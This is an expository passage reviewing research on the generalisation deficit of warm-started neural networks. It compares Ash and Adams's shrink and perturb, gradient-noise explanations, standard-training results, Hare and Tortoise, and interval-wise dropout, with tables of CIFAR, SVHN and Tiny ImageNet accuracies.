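Ash and Adams held back a random third of the CIFAR-10 images for testing and split the rest into two random halves. One network trained on the first half until it converged, and then on both halves. A fresh network trained on both halves from the start. This is about the mildest possible change of data, because the new images come from the same source as the old ones and all the labels are correct. The old images also stay in the training set, so the network has no opportunity to forget them.

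A ResNet-18 fitted its training images fully whether it was warm-started or freshly initialised. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the warm-started network scored 51.7% on the test images and the fresh one 56.2%. With Adam, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. Since both networks fitted the training data fully, the warm-started network's lower test accuracy comes entirely from worse generalisation.

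Ash and Adams repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house number photographs. They also tried two simpler models, a three-layer fully connected network and logistic regression (a linear classifier with no hidden layers).

| Data | Model | Fresh, SGD | Warm, SGD | Test deficit | Fresh, Adam | Warm, Adam | Test deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 4.5 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 3.6 |
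| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer | 39.0 | 37.4 | 1.6 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic | 40.5 | 39.6 | 0.9 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Three-layer | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logistic | 16.9 | 16.3 | 0.6 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | Three-layer | 76.5 | 75.4 | 1.1 | 76.7 | 69.4 | 7.3 |
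| SVHN | Logistic | 28.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

The deficit nearly vanishes for logistic regression, whose loss surface is convex, so gradient descent moves toward the same lowest loss from any starting point. The other two models have many sets of weights that fit the training data, and the starting point influences which set training finds. Deficits are mostly smaller on SVHN, an easier task than CIFAR-10, although the largest in the table, 7.3 points, is also on SVHN.

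A warm-started network learns something from the new images. The ResNet-18 trained with Adam scored 70.5% after training on the first half of the data and 74.4% after the second stage, while the fresh network reached 78.0%. The warm-started network therefore got about half the benefit of the extra data.

The deficit was larger when the first stage used a smaller share of the data. Ash and Adams also supplied CIFAR-10 to a ResNet-18 in instalments of 1,000 images, training to convergence after each one. The warm-started network fell further behind one trained from scratch as the dataset grew, but it trained much faster, which is the reason for using a warm start.

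Dead units, which badly harm networks that memorise random labels, do not seem to contribute to the lower test accuracy of warm-started classifiers. *DASH* (2024), which proposes a more selective version of Ash and Adams's remedy, found no dead units in a ResNet-18 trained on growing portions of CIFAR-10.

### What it costs to close the deficit

Stopping training on the first half of the data early does not prevent the harm. Ash and Adams saved a ResNet-18 every five epochs during this first stage and used each saved copy as a warm start. A few epochs were enough to lower the final accuracy. In 2021, Berariu and colleagues found that five to ten epochs with the Adam optimiser also lowered it, before the network had fitted all the images in the first half. Longer first stages did more damage.

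Next, Ash and Adams searched for settings that would eliminate the deficit. They tried batch sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128 with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and allowed the two stages to use different values. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the first stage, so the warm start saved no time.

A possible explanation comes from the correlation Ash and Adams measured between each warm-started network's weights at the start and end of the second stage. The networks that generalised well had kept little of their starting weights, so they had in effect started over. Logistic regression showed no such relationship.

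Adding random noise to the old weights led to the same trade-off between accuracy and training time. An ordinary warm start reached 50.8% in 13.6 minutes, and a fresh network averaged 55.2% in 34.0 minutes. With the largest amount of noise tested, the warm-started network reached 54.4% but took 165.3 minutes.

Techniques that discourage overfitting, known as regularisation, did not close the deficit either. Ash and Adams tried L2 penalties on large weights, penalties on overconfident predictions, and adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network. The strongest L2 penalty had the largest effect. It raised the warm-started network's test accuracy to 63.9%, above the 56.2% that the fresh network reached without a penalty, but it also raised the fresh network's accuracy to 72.7%. The test deficit therefore grew to 8.8 points, although accuracy varied a lot between runs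 at this setting.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a clearer example of a technique that helps warm-started and fresh networks almost equally. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 10% of its data for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it. Dropout raised the warm-started network's test accuracy by 10.9 points and the fresh network's by 10.1, so it narrowed the gap between them by less than a point. A remedy for warm-starting has to help the warm-started network more than the fresh one, and an experiment can show this only if it applies the remedy to both.

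### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams's own remedy changes the weights once, at the moment new data arrives. Each weight $\theta$ becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where the shrinkage factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $p$ is a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Training then continues as usual. With $\lambda = 1$ and no noise this is an ordinary warm start, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the random part is left, as in a fresh network. In practice they took the noise from a newly initialised network and scaled it down, because different kinds of weight usually start at different sizes.

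Shrinking the weights makes a network less confident without changing its predictions. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers, no biases and no normalisation, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies every output score by $\lambda^L$, so the class with the highest score stays the same. Suppose a four-layer network separates two classes, and for one image the correct class scores 10 points higher than the wrong one. The network gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, and the loss on that image is close to zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the gap shrinks to $10 \times 0.6^4 \approx 1.3$. The prediction is still correct, but its probability falls to about 79% and the loss rises to 0.24.

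Networks with biases or normalisation don't follow this rule exactly, but they tolerate shrinking well. The three-layer network with biases lost accuracy only when $\lambda$ fell below 0.6. A ResNet with batch normalisation is even more robust, because batch normalisation rescales each unit's values across a batch, which compensates for smaller weights.

Ash and Adams think the lower confidence helps by balancing the gradients. At the start of the second stage, a warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce almost no gradient, while the new images produce large gradients that dominate the updates. A fresh network learns from all the images at once. Shrinking raises the loss on the old images and so increases their gradients, which makes the two halves contribute about equally. Values of $\lambda$ and the noise that balanced the gradients better also reduced the test deficit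 more.

One of Ash and Adams's own experiments is hard to reconcile with this account. Shrinking and perturbing only the last layer also makes the network less confident about the old images, so it should enlarge their gradients too. Yet networks treated this way did no better than ordinary warm-started ones. Ash and Adams conclude that the whole network has to change. If so, unbalanced gradients are at most part of the problem, and something in the earlier layers must also be undone.

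In their experiments, CIFAR-10 arrived 1,000 images at a time. A ResNet-18 using the remedy with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of a network retrained from scratch each time new images arrived, and it trained much faster. Stronger shrinking gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch, still in less time. The remedy also closed the gap for a recurrent network that classified film reviews and for networks already trained with a heavy L2 penalty.

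Shrink and perturb resembles weight decay, since applying it after every update would amount to a strong, noisy L2 penalty. But weight decay throughout training did not remove the deficit, so the timing of the shrinking seems to matter.

Later results on weight penalties are more mixed. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) trained networks on half the data for 100 epochs and then on all of it for another 100. In most of the small networks, warm-starting with either L2 regularisation or L2 Init gave higher accuracy than training from scratch. Neither gave an advantage in VGG-16, a larger image classifier, where shrink and perturb did well and occasionally beat training from scratch.

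### How far the deficit extends

Berariu and colleagues reproduced the basic experiment in 2021 and then varied it. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, then on all of it for 500. By default, they used Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.001. They reset Adam's running statistics between the stages, so stale statistics can't explain the result. Unless they noted otherwise, the networks reached 100% training accuracy in both stages.

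The deficit appeared with all four optimisers they tried: Adam, RMSprop, SGD, and SGD with momentum. They took this as a sign that the warm-started networks descended the loss surface without difficulty but ended up in poorer minima.

Data usually changes less abruptly outside the laboratory, so Berariu and colleagues also tested a gradual transition. Training ran in a single stage of $N$ steps, equivalent to 500 epochs. At step $n$, they drew each example from the full training set with probability

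$$p = 1-\gamma^{50n/N},$$

and otherwise from the first half only. A smaller $\gamma$ means a faster transition. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for instance, 97% of the draws come from the full set after a tenth of the training. The networks still generalised worse, even when the bias towards the first half lasted only a small number of epochs. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the data also tends to change gradually.

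Dividing the data into more stages lowered the final test accuracy further, even though the last stage always used the full training set. Accuracy fell most when each stage introduced images mainly from new classes, which made consecutive stages differ more. Berariu and colleagues also varied the depth and width of the ResNet, and a significant deficit remained even in very deep and wide networks.

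They also tried to find which part of the network was damaged. They divided the ResNet-18 into six blocks, from the first convolution to the output layer, and gave some of them new random weights before the second stage. They had to reset the last four or five blocks to recover the accuracy of a fresh network. Keeping the first one or two didn't speed up training either, so nothing useful was left from the first stage. The need to reset so many blocks is consistent with Ash and Adams's failure to repair a network through its last layer alone. It is less consistent with *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, in which resetting the last layer performed well. The three studies used different training lengths and partly different networks, so the damage may have been in different places.

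### Lost gradient noise as an explanation

Berariu and colleagues suggest that the first stage removes noise that the network needs in the second. They start from the older idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. Around a flat minimum the loss rises slowly in every direction, so small disturbances, including small changes in the inputs, raise it much less than they would around a sharp one.

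On this view, training has two phases. In the exploration phase, the updates are noisy because each batch contains different images, and a large learning rate magnifies the noise. This noise moves the weights from one valley of the loss surface to another. They leave narrow valleys easily, so they tend to settle in a wide one. In the refinement phase, they move to the bottom of that valley.

Some of the gradient noise comes from details irrelevant to the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. Early in training, a network responds to these details and they push its weights in random directions, but it soon learns to ignore them. A warm-started network has learned this before it sees the full dataset, so its gradients are less noisy. It explores less and settles in a nearby valley of the loss, which may be narrow. The training loss still reaches its minimum, but test accuracy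 is lower.

If a lack of noise causes the deficit, a larger learning rate in the second stage should help by amplifying the noise that remains. When Berariu and colleagues raised the rate tenfold, the deficit shrank substantially. They suggest that the rest might be due to keeping the high rate constant, which leaves no proper refinement phase.

The result supports the hypothesis but also fits another explanation. A tenfold learning rate also moves the weights further from where they started, and Ash and Adams found that the warm-started networks that generalised well were those that had kept little of their starting weights. Overwriting the old weights might therefore help even if gradient noise plays no part. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the noise and the sharpness of the minima directly, or add noise without making the steps larger. The link between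 learning rate and sharpness is also disputed. Berariu and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which smaller learning rates did not lead to sharper minima.

Other explanations focus on what the network retains. *DASH* attributes the problem to noise that the network has memorised from individual images. Lyle and colleagues argue that the network needs to overwrite old features, so they raise the effective learning rate.

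### Does the deficit survive standard training?

ResNet-18 can reach about 95% on CIFAR-10, but Ash and Adams's freshly initialised networks reached 56% with SGD and 78% with Adam. Their main experiments left out data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule, which are both ordinary parts of training an image classifier. Data augmentation shows the network randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each image so that it can't simply memorise the originals. A learning-rate schedule starts with large steps and reduces them over time. In their basic comparison, Ash and Adams used a fixed rate of 0.001, which is the smallest rate in the standard schedule for a ResNet.

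The reviewers of *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* disagreed in 2020 about this omission. One praised it because such tricks might have distorted the comparison. Another objected that a small fixed learning rate could itself lead to a sharp minimum and poor generalisation, and said SGD should have a learning-rate schedule.

In response, Ash and Adams supplied CIFAR-10 to a ResNet in batches of 10,000 images and trained it with SGD and the standard learning-rate schedule after each batch arrived. The warm-started network still generalised worse than the fresh one, and shrink and perturb again removed the deficit. This answers the objection about the fixed learning rate, at least for that setting. It does not show what happens when weight decay and augmentation are added, and augmentation is the ingredient that most directly limits memorisation.

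*Revisiting Warm-Start Training*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reopened the dispute by arguing that earlier studies often ignored standard practice such as data augmentation. It reports that warm starts do not harm generalisation under standard training. The finding covers training from scratch, fine-tuning pretrained networks, and training foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that others adapt to many tasks.

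*DASH* had already compared plain and standard training with the same network. It divided the data into 50 portions, added them one at a time, and trained a ResNet-18 after each addition. The plain runs used SGD at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. The standard runs added weight decay and random crops and flips, and they reset the learning rate to 0.1 at each new portion before lowering it in steps.

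| Data | Training | Fresh | Warm start | Shrink and perturb | Test deficit of the warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 67.32 | 63.53 | 81.25 | 3.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.73 | 94.35 | 94.15 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 35.52 | 25.12 | 50.08 | 10.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 75.98 | 74.10 | 72.96 | 1.88 |

On CIFAR-10, the remaining deficit of 0.38 points is hardly distinguishable from random variation, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.14 for the fresh network and 0.31 for the warm-started one. This agrees with *Revisiting Warm-Start Training*. On CIFAR-100, a deficit of 1.88 points remains, with standard deviations of 0.1 or less. So standard training removes most of the harm, but not all of it for every dataset and sequence of stages. Fifty stages is a demanding test, because Berariu and colleagues had found that accuracy falls as the number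 of stages rises.

The learning rate appears to account for much of the difference. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set, and then on the full set for 160 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. The warm-started networks did consistently worse than fresh ones, and the smaller the first subset, the worse they did. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of the second stage, the deficit disappeared.

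In this set-up, the two networks can differ in learning rate as well as starting weights. After 100 epochs on the small subset, the learning rate has fallen to $0.1 \times 0.97^{100} \approx 0.005$, so without a reset the warm-started network would begin training on the full dataset at about a twentieth of the fresh network's rate. Some of its deficit may come from this lower rate rather than from the old weights. Pawlak also tried intermediate restart rates and found that larger ones led to higher final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 when the scheduled rate was still well above that made the deficit worse.

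The reset also starts with a high learning rate that later falls, unlike Berariu and colleagues' tenfold increase. Their hypothesis predicts that exploration followed by refinement should close the rest of the deficit, and it did in Pawlak's experiment. However, a deficit remained in Ash and Adams's scheduled run, which is a reason for caution. Pawlak used weight decay and added all the remaining data in one step, and either could explain the different outcome. When the first stage used heavily blurred copies of all the images instead of a small subset, resetting the learning rate nearly eliminated the deficit.

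A standard training schedule takes about the same number of epochs wherever the weights start. In *DASH*'s plain runs on CIFAR-10, the warm-started network needed 1,173 steps after the last portion of the data arrived, and the fresh one needed 5,161. In the standard runs, they needed 51,221 and 50,439. Warm starts did little harm in the standard runs but saved no time, a result similar to that of Ash and Adams's search over learning rates and batch sizes.

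Shrink and perturb looks less useful under standard training too. On CIFAR-100, *DASH* found that it did 1.1 points worse than an ordinary warm start. In the plain runs, however, it beat the fresh network by about 14 points on both datasets. Fully repairing the damage from a warm start would only bring the network level with a fresh one, so shrink and perturb must have done more than repair that damage in the plain runs.

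Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, help explain the surplus. They trained over 15,000 image classifiers on fixed datasets, so there was no warm start to repair. They divided training into stages and applied shrink and perturb between them, keeping the total number of updates the same. Without any other regularisation, this raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 55.5% to 63.1% on CIFAR-100. With tuned augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, it made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 94.7% with shrink and perturb and 95.0% with standard training, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.5% and 77.9%.

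Shrink and perturb is therefore a general regulariser as well as a treatment for warm starts. When it beats a fresh network in plain training, the same treatment would probably have given the fresh network part of that gain too. Ash and Adams noticed a slight benefit of this kind on a fixed dataset, but Zaidi and colleagues' figures suggest that it can be larger than the warm-start deficit.

Zaidi and colleagues found one exception, when some of the training labels were wrong. Shrink and perturb then improved test accuracy significantly, even alongside well-tuned augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule. A network that memorises wrong labels becomes less accurate on new images.

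## Do methods that keep networks trainable also keep them generalising?

Researchers judged most early remedies for lost plasticity by whether they kept the training loss low. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) attributes this to the assumption that minimising the training loss was the main objective. If that assumption is sound, a remedy that keeps a network trainable should also raise its accuracy on unseen examples. In 2024, Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far. They extended Ash and Adams's warm-start experiment by adding wrong labels to the first stage, and applied remedies for lost trainability and for poor generalisation to the same networks.

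### A small and mislabelled first stage

The experiment paired each of four datasets with a different network: MNIST with a three-layer fully connected network, CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with ViT-Tiny, and Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes and is the hardest of the four datasets.

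Lee and colleagues first trained a network on 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images, with 0% to 50% of the labels replaced by random ones. They then trained it on the full dataset with correct labels. They chose this sequence because it resembles reinforcement learning, where an agent gains experience and its targets become more accurate over time.

A network that trains for 100 epochs on a tenth of the data makes only a tenth of the updates it would make on the full dataset. To keep the number of updates equal, Lee and colleagues lengthened the first stage for smaller subsets, up to 1,000 epochs for the 10% subset. The second stage always lasted 100 epochs. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, and reset its running statistics between the stages.

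The first stage had almost no effect on final training accuracy. For every combination of subset size and label noise, final training accuracy was at least 97% on three of the pairs and 91% to 93% on CIFAR-100. The first stage did affect test accuracy, as the extreme combinations show.

| First stage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, correct labels | 98 | 81 | 51 | 43 |
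| All images, 50% label noise | 97 | 75 | 40 | 30 |
| 10% of images, correct labels | 98 | 74 | 45 | 18 |
| 10% of images, 50% label noise | 97 | 69 | 44 | 12 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that small subsets and noisy labels both harm generalisation, and that the two together are worse. Their results generally fit this pattern, with some exceptions. With half the labels wrong, the CIFAR-10 network scored lower after a first stage on 20% of the images (66%) than after one on 10% (69%). On CIFAR-100, the lowest score came from the full dataset with 50% noise, although those runs varied a lot.

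The loss was far larger on Tiny ImageNet than on the other datasets. To test whether VGG-16 was the cause, Lee and colleagues swapped the networks, training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The loss was still larger on Tiny ImageNet with either network, so the dataset seems to matter more than the network, though they ran each swap only twice.

They also varied Adam's settings. Changing how quickly the influence of past gradients decays made little difference. Raising $\epsilon$, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update that shrinks the steps for weights with small gradients, reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

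### The remedies side by side

Lee and colleagues ran their main comparison on the 10% subset with 50% label noise. Three of the four trainability remedies, regenerative regularisation (L2 Init), ReDo and CReLU, were also used in the random-label experiments. The fourth, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores, which is meant to stop a network from relying on the few features that already fit the data and neglecting the rest.

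They compared these methods with two ordinary defences against overfitting, an L2 penalty and data augmentation, and with two partial resets, head reset and shrink and perturb. Head reset returns the network's final layers to their initial weights. Their simplified version of shrink and perturb added no noise and set each weight to 80% of its initial value plus 20% of its current one.

| Network | CIFAR-10 train | CIFAR-10 test | CIFAR-100 train | CIFAR-100 test | Tiny ImageNet train | Tiny ImageNet test |
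|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 99.8 | 83.5 | 91.2 | 50.0 | 98.4 | 43.9 |
| Fresh, augmentation | 99.4 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 46.3 |
| Warm start | 99.8 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 44.2 | 97.2 | 11.5 |
| Warm, spectral decoupling | 99.7 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 44.4 | 99.7 | 11.8 |
| Warm, regenerative regularisation | 99.6 | 70.1 | 90.6 | 44.7 | 97.9 | 12.7 |
| Warm, ReDo | 99.8 | 68.2 | 90.8 | 44.5 | 97.2 | 11.8 |
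| Warm, CReLU | 99.7 | 67.8 | 89.0 | 44.0 | 96.4 | 11.8 |
| Warm, L2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 86.5 | 45.7 | 92.5 | 22.1 |
| Warm, augmentation | 99.3 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 51.1 | 96.3 | 22.7 |
| Warm, head reset | 99.7 | 69.3 | 91.1 | 44.5 | 97.9 | 17.7 |
| Warm, shrink and perturb | 99.7 | 77.1 | 91.5 | 46.7 | 98.1 | 22.9 |
| Warm, shrink and perturb, L2 and augmentation | 99.4 | 91.0 | 87.2 | 53.6 | 97.0 | 37.6 |

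The trainability remedies made the training loss fall faster but barely improved test accuracy. Their largest gain was 1.2 points, from regenerative regularisation on Tiny ImageNet, where the warm-started network was 32.4 points behind the fresh one. On CIFAR-10, ReDo and CReLU lowered test accuracy by more than two points.

The clearest example is Tiny ImageNet, where the untreated warm-started network was 1.2 points below the fresh network in training accuracy and 32.4 points below it in test accuracy. A wider train-test gap accounted for 31.2 points of the test difference. Spectral decoupling raised training accuracy to 99.7%, above the fresh network's 98.4%, but raised test accuracy by only 0.3 points. The L2 penalty lowered training accuracy to 92.5% but nearly doubled test accuracy.

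Lee and colleagues tested CReLU less thoroughly than the other methods. In the three larger networks, they used it only in the final layers and kept ReLU or its equivalent everywhere else, so their result is weak evidence of how CReLU would perform throughout a deep network.

Augmentation helped warm-started networks more than fresh ones, so it repaired some of the damage from warm-starting, but most of its effect on the CIFAR datasets was general improvement. It raised the warm-started CIFAR-10 network to 84.0%, slightly above the 83.5% of a fresh network trained without augmentation. A fresh network trained with augmentation reached 92.4%, which left the warm-started one 8.4 points behind. On CIFAR-100, augmentation reduced the gap from 5.8 points to 4.4, and on Tiny ImageNet from 32.4 to 23.6.

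Shrink and perturb acts only between the stages, so its baseline should be an untreated fresh network. Against that baseline, it left deficits of 6.4, 3.3 and 21.0 points on the three datasets, all smaller than augmentation's. It was the best single remedy by this measure, although augmentation gave higher raw accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. Combining it with L2 and augmentation brought the warm-started networks within 1.4 points of a fresh network with augmentation on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 on Tiny ImageNet. For L2 alone, there is no fresh network with the same penalty to compare against, so it is impossible to tell how much of its gain came from repairing the warm-start deficit.

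Replacing 100% of each weight instead of 80% would produce a fresh network, which scored higher on all three datasets. Shrink and perturb is therefore only worth using here if keeping the remaining 20% saves training time or preserves something useful.

Head reset helped only VGG-16, whose final layers hold about 18% of its weights, a larger share than in the other networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that head reset works well in reinforcement learning because the final layers of the networks used there can hold nearly 90% of the weights. In deep image classifiers, it leaves most of the weights unchanged.

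### Trainability had never been lost

These warm-started networks fitted the second dataset about as well as fresh ones, so the trainability remedies had almost no training deficit to close. The experiment shows that high trainability isn't enough for good generalisation and that improving it further doesn't help, but it doesn't show that these remedies are useless for a network that can no longer fit its training data. In their list of findings, Lee and colleagues say that better trainability need not improve generalisation when the network has retained its trainability, although their abstract states the result more broadly.

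Methods that keep networks trainable may still be a necessary first step, because test accuracy can't recover from a severe loss of trainability until that loss is repaired. The closest thing to evidence that they also preserve generalisation comes from Continual ImageNet, where continual backpropagation kept test accuracy from falling over thousands of tasks. Even this result is ambiguous, because the published scores are for test images only and continual backpropagation regularly gives units new random weights, which might help generalisation directly.

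Lee and colleagues' networks also went through only one change in the data, whereas networks on random-label benchmarks go through 50 or more. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier reports of lost trainability mostly came from small networks after prolonged training, and suggest that modern architectures are less prone to it. But their experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of having only one change.

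They also checked whether the usual warning signs predict poor generalisation. At the end of the first stage, they measured the size of the weights, their distance from their initial values, the share of zero activations, the share of zero gradients and the rank of the features, and correlated each with final test accuracy. None correlated strongly and consistently across the datasets and networks, although distance from the initial values showed a slight trend. These measures were already unreliable predictors of trainability, and they seem no better at predicting generalisation.

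### Hare and Tortoise

Resetting weights improves generalisation but discards some of what the network has learned, which is costly if the old data is no longer available. Lee and colleagues' own method is a gentler reset. It keeps two copies of the network, a fast one called the Hare and a slow one called the Tortoise. The Hare, with weights $\theta_h$, trains by gradient descent on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with learning rate $\alpha$:

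$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \alpha\nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}.$$

After each of these updates, the Tortoise's weights $\theta_t$ move a small distance toward the Hare's:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \mu\theta_t + (1-\mu)\theta_h.$$

With $\mu$ close to 1, the Tortoise is a moving average of the Hare's recent weights. At regular intervals the Hare restarts from that average:

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_t.$$

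The Tortoise makes the predictions. (The pseudocode printed in the paper assigns the average to the Hare by mistake. Taken literally, it would never update the Tortoise, and every reset would send the Hare back to where it began.)

Lee and colleagues took the idea from a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus learns quickly and forgets, while the neocortex accumulates knowledge slowly. In a neural network, the averaging smooths out changes that the Hare makes for one batch and reverses for the next. Each reset can move the Hare out of a poor minimum of the loss without erasing everything it has learned.

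The restraint is stronger when there is less data. Lee and colleagues set $\mu = 0.999$ and reset the Hare every 10 epochs. On the whole of CIFAR-10, with their batch size of 256, 10 epochs take about 1,960 updates. The weights the Tortoise held at one reset therefore contribute only $0.999^{1960}$, or 14%, of its weights at the next. On a tenth of the dataset, 10 epochs take only about 200 updates, and the contribution is still 82%. If the interval counts passes over the subset, the network changes slowly during the first stage, when half its labels are wrong. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from limiting the damage in that stage rather than repairing it in the second. On a tenth of Tiny ImageNet, which has twice as many images, the contribution is about two-thirds, so the restraint is weaker.

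Lee and colleagues used an L2 penalty and data augmentation for every network in their warm-start tests of Hare and Tortoise. In their plots, averaging the weights without any resets improved accuracy, especially for the vision transformer. Hare and Tortoise did better than both averaging alone and self-distillation, which trains the fast network to match the outputs of its average. This suggests that the resets provide a benefit beyond that of averaging.

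On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method beat shrink and perturb, head reset, and even fresh networks. But averaging raises accuracy by itself and would probably help a fresh network too, so beating a fresh network trained without it doesn't prove that the warm-start damage is gone. On Tiny ImageNet, where the damage was greatest, shrink and perturb worked better. Lee and colleagues infer that severe losses of generalisation call for a more radical reset. The weaker restraint on a larger dataset may also have contributed.

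A longer experiment divided each dataset into 10 parts and trained the networks for 100 epochs after each part arrived, while the share of wrong labels fell from 50% to zero. When the networks could still train on all the earlier data, Hare and Tortoise again did best on the two CIFAR datasets. It also avoided the sudden drops in accuracy that follow each use of shrink and perturb. On Tiny ImageNet, shrink and perturb did best despite those drops.

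In a second version, the networks could keep only 5,000 old examples. This should favour a method that preserves knowledge, because a network that has reset its weights can't relearn from data it no longer has. Hare and Tortoise remained strong on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the gap between it and shrink and perturb narrowed on Tiny ImageNet. Lee and colleagues later applied Hare and Tortoise to agents that play Atari games.

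### Why ordinary dropout falls short

Hare and Tortoise addressed poor generalisation, and Lee and colleagues did not test it on random labels. In 2025, Sangyeon Park and colleagues tested one method against each failure separately. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* starts from the fact that ordinary dropout helps against overfitting but does not prevent loss of plasticity.

Dropout switches off random units at each update and trains the subnetwork that remains. Park and colleagues suspected that every subnetwork loses plasticity, so combining them wouldn't help. They trained an eight-layer network on 50 random-label tasks with 1,400 MNIST images, and accuracy fell further below its first-task level at higher dropout rates. At the end of each epoch, they also drew 10 subnetworks and trained them on new labels. The subnetworks from runs with more dropout learned worse. This may be partly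 because higher dropout rates leave smaller subnetworks, and small networks are more vulnerable to plasticity loss.

Dropout also doesn't stop pre-activations from sinking. By the 30th task, the median pre-activation in the last hidden layer of the dropout network was approaching −2,500. ReLU outputs zero for any negative value, whether dropout is on or off.

For generalisation, the evidence is the warm-start experiment in which dropout helped the warm-started ResNet-18 hardly more than the fresh one.

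### Dropping positive and negative values at different rates

Activation by Interval-wise Dropout (AID) replaces ReLU with a random rule. In the version Park and colleagues tested, a unit passes on a positive pre-activation with probability $p$ and a negative one with probability $1-p$, and otherwise outputs zero. This is ordinary ReLU when $p=1$, while at $p=0.5$ the sign makes no difference and the unit is linear apart from the random dropping.

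At test time the unit is deterministic. It multiplies positive values by $p$ and negative ones by $1-p$, which gives its average output during training. With $p=0.9$, a pre-activation of 10 becomes 9, and one of −10 becomes −1. A unit whose pre-activations are all negative would be dead under ReLU, but during training with $p=0.9$ it still passes on a signal and receives a gradient about one time in ten.

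Park and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect AID to preserve plasticity. Earlier studies had found that deep linear networks, which have no activation function, do not lose it. For a network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and layers of $n$ units, Park and colleagues prove that

$$L_{\text{AID}} \;\geq\; L_{r_p} + \frac{4p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}\left\lVert W_2\left(\tfrac12 W_1x\right) - W_2\,r_p(W_1x)\right\rVert^2.$$

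Here $x$ is the input, $r_p$ is the test-time version of the activation, $L_{\text{AID}}$ is the expected squared error with random dropping, and $L_{r_p}$ is the error without it. The last term measures how far the network's output is from that of a linear network with the same weights. Making $L_{\text{AID}}$ small therefore requires keeping this distance small too. Ordinary dropout after ReLU instead penalises the size of the output, which does not encourage the network to be linear.

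The guaranteed pull is weak in practice. At $p=0.9$ the factor multiplying the distance is $0.56/n$, or about 0.001 for layers of 512 units, and at $p=0.99$ it is more than ten times smaller. The actual penalty may be larger than this lower bound, but the theorem still describes the direction of AID's influence better than it explains AID's success.

### AID on both failures

The trainability tests used permuted MNIST (800 tasks) and random-label MNIST (200 tasks), each with two optimisers and two learning rates. AID and DropReLU both kept training accuracy high in every condition. DropReLU is an older method that randomly switches units between ReLU and a linear function. CReLU, ReDo and continual backpropagation helped in most conditions but failed in some, while shrink and perturb and L2 Init often worked poorly at low learning rates.

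AID's pre-activations shifted about as much as dropout's over the first ten tasks, yet the AID network kept learning. Its pre-activations later stayed much closer to zero than dropout's. Park and colleagues conclude that the initial shift may not be the main cause of lost plasticity, which complicates the usual account of sinking pre-activations.

To test generalisation, they first repeated the warm-start experiment on CIFAR-100 with AID in place of dropout. They report 3.3 points for AID and 10.9 for the untreated network. They call these figures improvements, but the figures support the paper's argument only if they measure how far warm-started networks fall below fresh ones on the test set. If so, AID removed about 70% of that deficit, whereas dropout removed less than a tenth.

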